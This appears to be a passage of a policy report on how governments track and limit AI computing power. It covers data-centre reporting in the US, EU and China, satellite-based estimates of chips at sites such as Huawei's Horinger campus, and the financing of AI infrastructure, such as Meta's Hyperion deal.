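China appears to be even more vulnerable to a general chip shortage. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, based on tables of what each industry buys from the others. A 2022 report by an American industry group found a smaller gap. According to Finviz, it projected that a blockade of Taiwan would reduce output by 11% in the United States and 16% in China, a loss about 1.5 times as large. The two studies model different things, so they are better evidence that China is more exposed than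 of how much more.

These estimates cover whole economies, which use chips in everything from cars to washing machines. For AI chips the pattern is probably reversed, with the United States depending more on TSMC than China does. If TSMC stopped production, Nvidia's output would nearly stop too. Huawei could continue with processors from SMIC and memory from CXMT, as long as those suppliers could still get materials and spare parts. China could no longer smuggle or rent new Nvidia chips, but it would keep a larger share of its own production than the United States would. American companies would still have most of the world's installed AI chips, but for a time they could add almost none.

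## What governments know about data centres on their own soil

A government can inspect a data centre on its own soil, require the owner to report on it, or refuse it a grid connection, all without relying on export law or foreign customs officers. The United States, China and the EU all collect information from data centre operators, but mostly to manage electricity. Officials therefore tend to learn how much power a site uses and who runs it, but seldom which chips it holds, and almost never what the chips are computing.

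### The American cluster register

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required anyone who acquired or held a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power to the Commerce Department. A cluster counted as large if it could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, stood in a single data centre and had fast network links between its machines. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

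The threshold was vague because the order did not specify how many bits each number should have. Reaching 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second would have taken about 100,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers, but only about 50,000 with 8-bit ones. The register would also have recorded a cluster's size but not what it was used for, which the order left to separate reports on training runs.

BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Since then the federal government has asked about data centres mainly when collecting energy statistics.

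### Energy statistics

According to ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), Congress gave federal agencies broad powers to collect energy information during the fuel shortages of the 1970s. The agencies have barely used these powers on data centres. Surveys of utilities usually divide sales into residential, commercial, industrial and transport, so a data centre's consumption is counted together with that of offices and factories, according to Grist's *Where Data Center Electricity Use Is Soaring Highest*.

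The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US Energy Department's statistics agency, tried to survey cryptocurrency mines in 2024 under emergency authority. It stopped after two mining companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive, according to Reuters reporter Kearney. In March 2026 it took a more cautious approach to data centres, starting with voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. The EIA identified 196 companies in these areas and asked each about at least one data centre (EIA, 2026). The questions covered electricity use, cooling, on-site generation and some details of the servers.

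On 27 November 2026 the EIA proposed an annual national survey of every data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. It expects about 1,400 replies, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). In April the agency's head had told Senator Warren, in a letter her office published, that he planned a mandatory survey (EIA, 2026), but the EIA did not state in the November notice whether companies must reply. Comments close on 26 January 2027.

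Even a complete survey would be of little use for export enforcement. The EIA would publish only totals, and confidentiality law restricts the individual replies to statistical purposes, so BIS could not search them for a building with more chips than its owner had bought.

A second source of information will depend less on the data centres' cooperation. Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) quotes a sponsor's fact sheet as saying that utilities would have to separately report the electricity they sell to data centres. A data centre can't avoid this by ignoring a questionnaire. But utilities don't sell the electricity that a site generates for itself, and some of the largest AI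 sites have their own gas turbines.

Another bill would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report yearly to the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The bill concerns environmental effects, and Congress has not passed it.

### Who can refuse a connection in the United States

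The US federal government has less power than the states to block a data centre. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, argued that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had jurisdiction over large users connecting to interstate power lines. FERC declined to take over the connection process in June 2026, according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. It told six regional grid operators to justify or improve their rules, and left decisions about sites to the states (Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026)).

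One of those operators, PJM, has proposed a registry of every user of 50 megawatts or more at a single location, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. PJM's region includes Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The registry would set a baseline for each site's service and alert PJM to any increase. It would include factories as well as data centres, and would track electricity rather than chips.

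Texas has gone furthest. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals for large new data centres seeking to join the state's main grid until regulators had audited the projects. The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), sent a survey of more than 250 questions to 247 projects requesting at least 75 megawatts and 214 requesting between 25 and 75. KEDT's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) lists the survey's nine sections, which include power supply, water, financial assistance, and ownership and controlling interests, but none is devoted to chips or the work they do.

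By early December, 95% of the projects had replied, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). That rate is high for Texas, where many developers had ignored the state's earlier surveys of water use, and the threat to their grid connections probably helped. ERCOT will publish individual answers only from projects that agree, and only six were willing. It offered to name the county instead of giving coordinates. Texas officials will know much more about these sites than the public does.

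Ed Hirs, an energy economist at the University of Houston, objected that the survey's questions about finance and ownership go beyond what ERCOT needs to run a grid and may drive developers away. The objection is fair if the survey is only meant to help ERCOT run the grid, but someone who wants the state to know who controls its computing power would consider those questions the most useful ones.

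The pause shows that a state can stop new construction quickly. It did not switch off existing data centres, and a company could still build in another state. Abbott's elected successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium, which would have the same limits unless other states joined.

Requests for electricity are also a poor guide to what companies will build, and an analyst who added up those in Texas would greatly overestimate the state's future computing power. By late July 2026 large users had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. About 90% of the requested power was for data centres. ERCOT now asks one group of projects for evidence such as a lease and permits.

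### The EU's two registers

The EU already has the kind of national reporting that the EIA is proposing. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report each year to their national government or directly to an EU database. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The reports cover the owner, operator, location, electricity and water use, and various measures of efficiency, but the rules do not require a list of AI chips by model. The public sees totals by country.

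In its first assessment, published in 2025, the European Commission had reports from only about a third of the data centres it thought had to report. Member states enforce the directive, so the Commission can't fine a data centre that doesn't reply. Texas got a much better response to a longer questionnaire because ERCOT controlled something the companies needed.

The EU's other register covers models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also document the computing power, training time and energy used. These duties apply to any model offered in the EU, wherever it was trained, so the Commission can learn about a training run in Virginia that no American agency requires the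 company to report.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives the Commission real power over access to the European market but not over the hardware, because a company that withdrew a model from Europe could still run it in Texas. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes.

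The two registers have no common entry, because one lists data centres by electricity use and the other lists models by training compute. Neither is designed to show which data centre a model was trained in, so a Commission official who wanted to match them would have to ask the developer.

In the EU, as in the United States, local and national governments hold most of the power to block construction. Since 2024, for instance, the Dutch government has barred most new data centres that cover more than 10 hectares and need at least 70 megawatts, except in two municipalities. The EU itself has no similar power to refuse a building permit.

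### China's approvals and computing hubs

Chinese officials see a data centre's plans before construction starts. Under national rules from 2023, a project expected to use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year needs an energy review, usually from a provincial or local development and reform commission. That much electricity is an average draw of less than 0.6 megawatts, close to the EU's threshold. The applicant must describe the equipment that will use the energy, and the commission can refuse approval. State companies run the electricity grids, so the government can also check how much electricity a site uses.

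The Chinese government can also influence which chips data centres use. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips and had required projects less than 30% complete to remove any foreign ones. Neither the US government nor the EU has given its own data centres a similar instruction.

China's national plan for where to build data centres is called Eastern Data, Western Computing. In 2022 the government designated eight computing hubs, several of them in inland provinces with cheap land and electricity, to move work away from the crowded coast. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that in 2023 China had 14 national supercomputing centres, 633 large and hyperscale data centres, and 60 "intelligent computing" centres for AI. The project aimed for 300 exaflops of national capacity in 2025, or 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>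 operations a second with 32-bit numbers.

That total is almost impossible to compare with an estimate in H100-equivalents. An H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, but about 495 trillion in a shortened format that Nvidia also offers for 32-bit work. The Chinese target therefore equals 4.5 million H100s at the first rate and 600,000 at the second. The target also includes ordinary servers. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.9 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025 lies between the two figures, and neither confirms nor contradicts the official target.

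Officials in Beijing have a different problem because a finished data centre may be mostly idle. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that as much as 80% of China's new AI computing capacity was unused. In July Reuters reported that many centres were running at 20–30% of capacity and that the government had begun a national assessment. These figures are rough and come from unnamed or second-hand sources, but the need for an assessment suggests that planners did not know how much of the new capacity was in use. Local governments compete for investment and for a place in the national plan, which gives them a reason to announce large numbers and not to disclose how much capacity is unused.

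| Measure | Who receives the information | Threshold | Power | Chips | Owner | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (revoked January 2025) | Commerce Department | 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second | No | Total computing power | Yes | Only through separate reports on training runs |
| US energy survey (proposed) | EIA | 1 MW of computing equipment | Yes | Unclear; the pilots asked about servers | Operator | No |
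| Texas audit | ERCOT | 25 MW requested from the grid | Yes | No dedicated section | Yes | No dedicated section |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | National governments and an EU database | 500 kW of computing equipment | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training | Energy used in training | No | The model's developer | Training only |
| Chinese energy review | Development and reform commissions | 5 million kWh a year | Yes, as planned | Planned equipment | Yes | Not reliably |

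### How outsiders estimate a site

Foreign governments and researchers can't read these files, but they can look at the buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate the number of chips from a satellite image.

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and most data centres remove it with equipment that is visible from above. Epoch AI looks for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. It identifies the type of cooling unit and counts the fans. A statistical model based on hundreds of commercial products then estimates how much heat each unit can remove:

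IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

The method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. But at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it first mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI now thinks its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI's published method doesn't give detailed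 instructions for analysing the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in the Inner Mongolian computing hub, shows what this can reveal about a country that publishes little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows it building by building:

- Workers began clearing land in October 2023.
- The first AI building was running by June 2025. A satellite camera records colours at slightly different moments, so spinning fans leave coloured smears in the image.
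- In March 2026 a second building had cooling towers but no visible water vapour, and a crane still stood over it. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside.
- A third was running by August, which brought the site to 170 megawatts of IT power.

The image does not show the chips or how many there are. Epoch AI infers the likely type from who owns the site, when it opened and which chips the owner had at the time. For Horinger, it assumes Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C and estimates computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with 2.1 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent. By Epoch AI's figures, Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

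### If the chip type is wrong

The same 170 megawatts could support much more computing with better chips. Nvidia's B200 uses about 1 kilowatt. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by about 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server and other computing equipment, so each B200 needs about 1.74 kilowatts of IT power, and Horinger could hold about 98,000 of them. By the American measure of total processing performance, a B200 equals 2.27 H100s, so the site's total would be about 222,000 H100e.

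| Assumed chips | IT power per H100e | Computing power at 170 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B and 910C (Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger) | 2.1 kW | 81,000 H100e |
| Ascend 910C only | 1.8 kW | 95,000 H100e |
| Google's mix of chips in Omaha | 1.2 kW | 143,000 H100e |
| Nvidia B200 | 0.77 kW | 222,000 H100e |

The second row uses the ratio from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, another site in Inner Mongolia, and the third the ratio from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. A mistake about the chips could make the estimate wrong by a factor of 2.7, much more than the usual error in the power estimate. If the Ascend assumption is right, an error of a factor of 1.4 either way in the power estimate gives a range of 58,000 to 113,000 H100e.

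The assumption that Horinger uses Huawei chips is probably sound, because Huawei has good reason to use its own and a report about the next building mentions Ascend 950s. The assumption is less certain for the VNET site. Epoch AI estimates from the site's 221 megawatts that it holds 123,000 H100 equivalents, assuming the chips are Ascend 910Cs, but it calls its identification of ByteDance as their owner and user "speculative". If the site held smuggled B200s instead, it would have about 290,000 H100 equivalents.

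The estimate for Horinger also depends on a local statistic. Satellite images can show that a building's fans are running, but not how many of its racks are empty. Epoch AI therefore multiplies each building's capacity by the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone, about 76%. If the true share were 40%, Horinger would have about 43,000 H100e.

Electricity use becomes a worse guide to computing power as chips change. Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha site will use 67% more IT power in 2028 than now but have four and a half times the computing power. Horinger's power use would double by early 2028, while its computing power would rise by about three-quarters. An official who saw only the electricity bills would think Horinger was growing faster, and a cap on data centres in megawatts would limit computing power much more for Huawei's chips than for Google's.

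### Whether a large site can be hidden

A very large data centre is hard to hide from its host government. A 500-megawatt campus takes months to build, its backup generators normally need air-quality permits in the United States, and neighbours and local reporters notice it.

Epoch AI's catalogue still covered only about 46% of the world's AI computing power in December 2026, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably missing because Epoch AI concentrates on large and recent sites, not because anyone concealed it. A Harvard-led study of American hyperscale data centres, described by Grist, had similar gaps. The 142 it could verify in Virginia used about 15% of the electricity sold in the state, while the state's largest utility has estimated that data centres bought 28% of what it sold there. The percentages are shares of different totals and the study left out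 smaller sites, but researchers evidently missed a great deal even in the world's most closely watched data-centre market.

Some data centres are hard to assess from outside even after someone has found them. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio as a mixture of weatherproof tents, Meta's own buildings and space in shared ones. In a shared building, observers can work out the total heat from the cooling equipment but can't tell whose machines produce it. A few thousand chips drawing 5 megawatts would attract little attention inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity.

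Splitting a project into small sites works better against some thresholds than others. A site that requested just under 25 megawatts from the Texas grid would have escaped the audit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts total facility power at about 1.3 times IT power, which leaves 19 megawatts for the computing equipment. That is enough to run B200s equivalent to about 25,000 H100e, which at 40% of peak speed could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than four months. Seven such sites would have as much grid power as Horinger has IT power, and none would have had to answer ERCOT's questions.

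The lower thresholds are much harder to avoid. A site with just under 1 megawatt of B200s, too small for the proposed American survey, would need about six years for the same run. One just below the EU's 500 kilowatts would need more than a year even for a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. Nobody has yet shown that a frontier model can be trained across hundreds of such sites. Both thresholds seem low enough for now, though each new generation of chips will give sites below them more computing power.

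Military sites are the clearest exception. The host government knows about its own military data centres, but its energy statisticians may not, and the EU's reporting rules exclude them. A foreign analyst can look for cooling units and power lines but can't expect a public permit or a company announcement to confirm what they are for. Even underground, the chips would need electricity and give off heat. A foreign intelligence agency looking in the right place ought to be able to detect a hidden site with 100,000 H100s, which would need at least 125 megawatts, but it might miss one with 5,000.

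### From a building to its work

Even a government that knew about every building and every chip would not know what the chips were being used for. The hardware at Stargate Abilene in Texas is among the best documented in the world. Epoch AI has six sources for the site's power capacity, and Crusoe, the developer, has published a chip count. But the site's main user is OpenAI, which rents the computing power through Oracle. A form that asked only who owned the building would not reveal who was using the chips, or whether they were being used to train a new model or to answer questions.

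Annual electricity reports also can't establish whether a data centre has hosted a training run large enough to require notification under the AI Act. A run of that size, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% of peak. At 1.25 kilowatts a chip, that is roughly 9 million kilowatt-hours, or 1% of what a steadily running 100-megawatt data centre uses in a year, which is too little to noticeably change the site's annual total. More frequent readings might reveal training that the operator did not disguise, but none of these governments routinely collects them for that purpose.

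The operator's records could show which customer used which chips and when. Chinese officials could probably demand them already. The Commission can ask a developer about a model on the European market, and Congress could give an American agency the power to question cloud companies about their largest customers. An inspector with those records would still have to check that they were complete, and the electricity figures would help with that. If a site's records accounted for 60 megawatts of work and its meter showed 100, the inspector would know to ask about the other 40.

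## Seeing and limiting the money

Someone has to pay for a data centre long before it starts running, so a government could learn about new computing power from financial records years before it could from electricity bills. If officials could also block the funding, they could prevent construction without visiting the site. Their ability to do either depends on who is paying, and that changed quickly in 2025 and 2026.

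### Who pays

Until recently, the largest technology companies paid for nearly everything out of operating cash flow, the money their ordinary business brings in. That cash now barely covers their spending on property and equipment. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $496.7 billion on these in the first nine months of 2026 and had $498 billion of operating cash flow, according to a Turkish financial news report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier, they had $144.3 billion left over. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the nine-month spending at more than $515 billion, probably because its figure includes equipment on finance leases, which resemble buying in instalments.

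The bond market is the largest outside source of money. At the end of 2025 the five largest hyperscalers owed 3% of outstanding high-quality corporate debt in US dollars, but by early May they accounted for over 15% of the year's new issues, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Some of the money comes from Europe. Hyperscalers had raised $48 billion in European currencies in 2026, more than triple the total for 2025, according to Apollo's *Europe Is Financing the US AI Buildout*. Apollo, an investment firm, finances AI projects itself, so it has an interest in the trend.

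Private credit (loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets) has grown even faster as a source of funding. The Bank of England cites an OECD estimate that the share of private credit financing AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Much of this money goes through special purpose vehicles.

Lenders also accept chips as security. The neocloud CoreWeave has borrowed against its GPUs since 2023 and owed about $35.6 billion in total by mid-2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Has Exploded 4X To Nearly $500 Billion*. The Daily Upside's *Meta, SpaceX Detail New Financing Plans as Capital Squeeze Hits AI Industry* reports that SpaceX announced a $40 billion GPU leasing deal with Apollo in October. That month or shortly before, Broadcom, which helps other companies design chips, began raising $60 billion to finance chips for Anthropic and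 others, according to Vossos's *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise*. Most AI debt has so far paid for buildings. JP Morgan expects chips to need over $2 trillion of funding in five years, but investors in the deepest markets prefer to lend for more than ten years, and nobody knows whether a chip will still earn money by then.

Suppliers also finance their own customers. In a circular deal, a chip or cloud company invests in an AI developer, and the developer promises to buy the investor's products. The investor then reports sales that it partly funded. Nvidia has also signed preliminary agreements with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to attract more than $500 billion from other investors. It may choose to backstop up to $125 billion of this, meaning it would bear some of the loss if a deal goes wrong.

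States also provide capital. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, was among the first investors in OpenAI's Stargate venture. In October 2025 it joined BlackRock, Microsoft, Nvidia and others in agreeing to buy the American company Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. In China, the third phase of the national semiconductor fund raised 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion, from the finance ministry, state banks and other state investors in 2024. In January 2025, Bank of China promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan of financing over five years. Both figures are for money available, rather than the amount Chinese chipmakers and data centres have received. Local governments add more, and there is no reliable public total.

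### Spent, borrowed and promised

Newspapers often put these sums side by side as if they measured the same thing. The table separates them.

| Kind of figure | Amount | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent | $497 billion, or over $515 billion with a wider definition | January to September 2026 | Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft |
| Planned | $720–740 billion | Whole of 2026, as of October | The same four companies |
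| Borrowed (Morgan Stanley) | $466 billion | January to September 2026 | AI-related debt |
| Borrowed (Goldman Sachs) | $489 billion | January to 22 July 2026 | AI-related debt |
| Promised | $288 billion | Autumn 2026 | Oracle's data-centre leases that have not started |
| Promised | $183 billion in leases and $238 billion in other contracts | 31 March 2026 | Meta, including some spending unrelated to AI |
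| Promised | $1.4 trillion | Deals since 2023 | Future revenue in 14 circular deals |
| Projected | $10.3 trillion | Through 2032 | AI infrastructure worldwide |

The amounts overlap, so adding them up would count some computing power more than once. If Oracle borrows $10 billion, buys servers with it and rents them to OpenAI, the same computing power can appear as Oracle's debt, Oracle's capital spending and OpenAI's promise to pay. Goldman Sachs's debt total is higher than Morgan Stanley's even though it ends ten weeks earlier, so the two banks must be counting different things.

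Meta's two commitments come to about $421 billion, seven times the long-term debt on its balance sheet on the same date. It can't cancel the $238 billion in contracts, but only about $90 billion of that falls due in 2026 and 2027.

The $1.4 trillion figure comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, report that investors in the 14 deals put in about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt. Customers promised roughly $1.50 of future revenue for every dollar of finance. If one large customer failed, its suppliers would lose their sales to it and the value of their investment in it at the same time, and the debt in those deals would also lose value.

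The last row is the weakest evidence because it is a forecast. *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026) describes the analysis it comes from. Such forecasts have changed quickly. According to the Bank of England, analysts in December 2025 expected hyperscalers to spend less than $600 billion in 2028, and by July 2026 they expected more than $1 trillion.

### Following the money at Hyperion

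Hyperion is a data-centre campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta (2025) announced in October that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm, would own 80% of a joint venture that holds the campus, and that Meta would keep 20%. The owners expect to spend about $27 billion on buildings, power, cooling and network connections, not including the chips.

Meta contributed land and half-finished buildings to the venture. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion of cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. Blue Owl raised part of its money by selling bonds privately to the asset manager PIMCO and a few others, and Morgan Stanley arranged the sale. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, according to Fortune (2025), which identifies the issuer as Beignet. The investment blogger findvalue23, in *Study*, adds that Beignet owns another company,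 Laidley, which will own the finished campus. Meta's announcement names neither company.

Meta will be the tenant. Its quarterly report for March 2026 shows that the leases start in 2029, initially last four years, and can run for up to 20. The first four years will cost about $12.31 billion, or roughly $3.1 billion a year. Bondholders would normally worry about a tenant who can leave after four years, so Meta guaranteed the value of the property. If it leaves and certain conditions apply, it must pay any shortfall between what the campus is then worth and a guaranteed value, initially about $28 billion. For example, if the guaranteed value had fallen to $24 billion when Meta left in 2033, and the campus was worth $15 billion, Meta would owe $9 billion.

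findvalue23 also reports that Meta must pay for construction costs above 105% of the budget, and that the four-year periods exist to stop rating agencies from treating the leases as debt. Meta gives a different reason for the short leases, flexibility, and both may be true.

The arrangement hardly shows on Meta's balance sheet. Under American accounting rules, a company includes a venture of this kind in its own accounts only if it controls the decisions that most affect the venture's finances. Meta judged that these were decisions about finding new tenants and selling property, which it does not control, even though it manages the construction. Its balance sheet therefore shows only its $2.37 billion investment. A note to the accounts gives its maximum possible loss as $45.99 billion:

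| Part of the maximum loss | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Investment so far | 2.37 |
| First four years of leases | 12.31 |
| Guarantee | About 28 |
| Future contributions (the remainder) | About 3.3 |

Bisnow's *Meta Pushes Its Largest Data Center Project Off Its Books* calls the deal an inflection point in this use of special purpose vehicles. Although the project is off Meta's books, anyone who reads the note can learn most of what matters about Meta's side of the deal. The other side is much harder to reconstruct.

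| Authority | What it would see | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Meta's stake, leases, guarantee and maximum loss; confidential reports on private funds | A public prospectus, since private bond sales do not need one; a full list of bondholders |
| Bank supervisor | Any bonds a bank owns; a bank's loans to Blue Owl's funds | Lending by funds and insurers |
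| Insurance supervisor (in America, a state) | Each bond that an insurer owns directly | Bonds inside a fund that the insurer has bought into |
| Foreign government | Meta's public accounts; what its own banks and insurers own; satellite images | Confidential reports to American regulators |

American officials could learn more by sharing their records, and the heads of the main regulators already meet in a council on financial stability. But even a complete list of Hyperion's lenders would not show how many chips Hyperion will hold. Meta's accounts report all its servers and network equipment worldwide as one line, $106 billion at cost, without listing models, quantities or locations.

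Loans secured on chips are more promising, because a careful lender wants a list of its collateral and the right to check it. In the United States, lenders also normally file a public notice naming the borrower and the collateral, so that other lenders know of their claim. The notice can be as vague as "all assets", and the detailed list stays with the lender. A government with the power to demand those lists could compare them with export records, although the lists would not include smugglers who pay cash.

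### What regulators say they don't know

Financial regulators have trouble finding out who would lose money if the AI boom ended, which is a different question from who controls the chips.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks and regulators from the major economies, published its first dedicated study of private credit, the *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit*, in May 2026. It estimates the market at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024, about half of it in the United States. Regulators have no common definition of private credit and little information about individual loans and funds. Banks in the countries that supplied data had extended about $220 billion in credit lines to private credit funds, but commercial data suggest more than twice as much.

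The Asian Banker's *FSB flags supervisory data gaps across $2T private credit market* reports that fund borrowing and insurers' holdings are difficult to measure. American Banker's *Private credit opacity poses risk to financial system* notes that useful data may be behind paywalls. Many borrowers have no public credit rating. Some private equity firms own insurers that lend in the same market, so a firm could lose money through several of its holdings at once.

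Those figures may leave out much of the AI build-out. The FSB counts direct loans to medium-sized companies, which probably excludes the debt for a $27 billion campus leased to Meta. Its data also end before most of the AI borrowing began. In January 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimated that private credit funds had more than $200 billion in loans to AI companies, up from almost nothing some years earlier.

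The US Federal Reserve can see more of the bank lending. In a May 2025 note, its staff used confidential loan reports from the largest American banks and found about $95 billion in lending commitments to private credit funds. Those reports show what a bank lends to a fund, but not where the fund then lends the money. Similarly, the European Central Bank collects data on individual bank loans to companies, down to €25,000, but has nothing as complete for loans from funds.

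The Bank of England has become more worried about borrowing. In its *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025), it expected outside investors to finance about half of AI infrastructure spending, mostly through debt. By July 2026 it thought complex structures were making it harder to identify "where risk ultimately sits". The IMF changed its view even more. According to Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish news report, the IMF's chief economist at the time said in October 2025 that companies were paying for the boom mainly with equity, so a fall need not spread through the financial system. A year later the IMF was warning about debt and circular deals.

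The FSB (2026) has urged authorities to close the data gaps and agree on definitions, but its decisions are not binding. Better data would help governments foresee a financial crisis and might also reveal large projects early. But the data would still be in dollars, and it is much harder to work out a number of chips from a loan to a company with many kinds of assets than from Nvidia's revenue.

### American powers over investment

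The US government has several strong financial powers, and nearly all of them depend on someone involved being foreign.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. Since 2020 it has also reviewed some smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, if the investor gets a board seat or access to technical secrets. The committee can demand changes to a deal, and the president can block it or order a sale. The committee mostly doesn't review ordinary loans, purely passive stakes, or new data centres that foreign companies build away from sensitive sites. In May 2024 President Biden ordered a Chinese-owned cryptocurrency mining company to sell its land beside a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. The US government could use the same process to stop a Gulf fund from buying a stake in an AI developer, but the developer could look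 for the money elsewhere.

The outbound investment rule covers money going the other way. Since 2 January 2025 it has prohibited some American investments in Chinese companies that work on chips, AI or quantum technology, and required investors to tell the Treasury about others. For AI, the rule uses training compute:

- Americans may not invest in a Chinese developer of a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 10<sup>24</sup> if the training data are mainly biological sequences.
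- They must report an investment if the model used more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations.
- Other provisions depend on the model's purpose, such as military use or mass surveillance.

An investor has to ask the Chinese company how much compute it used, so the Treasury could learn something from the rule that isn't in export records. But investors report a permitted deal only after it closes, up to 30 days later, and don't have to report most purchases of publicly traded shares. The rule doesn't cover ordinary loans unless they give the lender rights like a shareholder's.

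Congress wrote the policy into law with the COINS Act, which President Trump signed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The act extends the policy to hypersonic weapons and high-performance computing, and to countries such as Russia and Iran. It gives the Treasury 450 days, until mid-March 2027, to write new regulations, and the 2025 rule stays in force until they take effect. Both the rule and the act withhold American money and expertise from Chinese companies, but neither limits what the same investors may spend within the United States.

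Sanctions can do far more damage to a single company. Foreign banks need accounts at American banks to settle payments in dollars, so the Treasury can threaten to cut off a bank in Dubai or Singapore from those accounts if it serves a sanctioned customer. Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect is strongest here. Washington has imposed only mild sanctions on SMIC, China's main chipmaker. Americans may not trade SMIC's publicly traded securities, but other investors may, and the company can raise money in Shanghai. Full sanctions on a company as large as Huawei would also hurt its banks and suppliers in many countries and give them a reason to settle payments in yuan.

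The president could not use even full sanctions to limit the American build-out. The main sanctions law covers property and transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, so it does not authorise him to forbid Microsoft from building with its own money.

The US government also agreed in August 2025 to take about 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which Congress had already set aside as chipmaking subsidies. The government has no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gives up majority control of its foundries. The deal gives Washington some protection against losing an American chipmaker, and its share of revenue from H200 sales gives it an interest in Nvidia's exports to China. Neither arrangement reduces investment, and the Intel stake was meant to support it.

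### European and Chinese powers

In the EU, the country where a foreign investment takes place decides whether to block it. A 2019 regulation lets the European Commission and other member states comment on the deal. In December 2025, the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a revision that would require every country to screen investments in sensitive fields, including AI and chips, but would leave final decisions to national governments.

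The Commission has a stronger power over buyers with state money behind them. Under its foreign subsidies rules, it can prohibit a large takeover if a non-EU government's support distorts the market. In 2024 it let e&, a company that the United Arab Emirates controls, buy several Central European telecoms businesses only after e& gave up an unlimited state guarantee. The rules could matter if a Gulf fund bought a European cloud company, but the test is fair competition, so a well-funded buyer that pays a market price may pass it.

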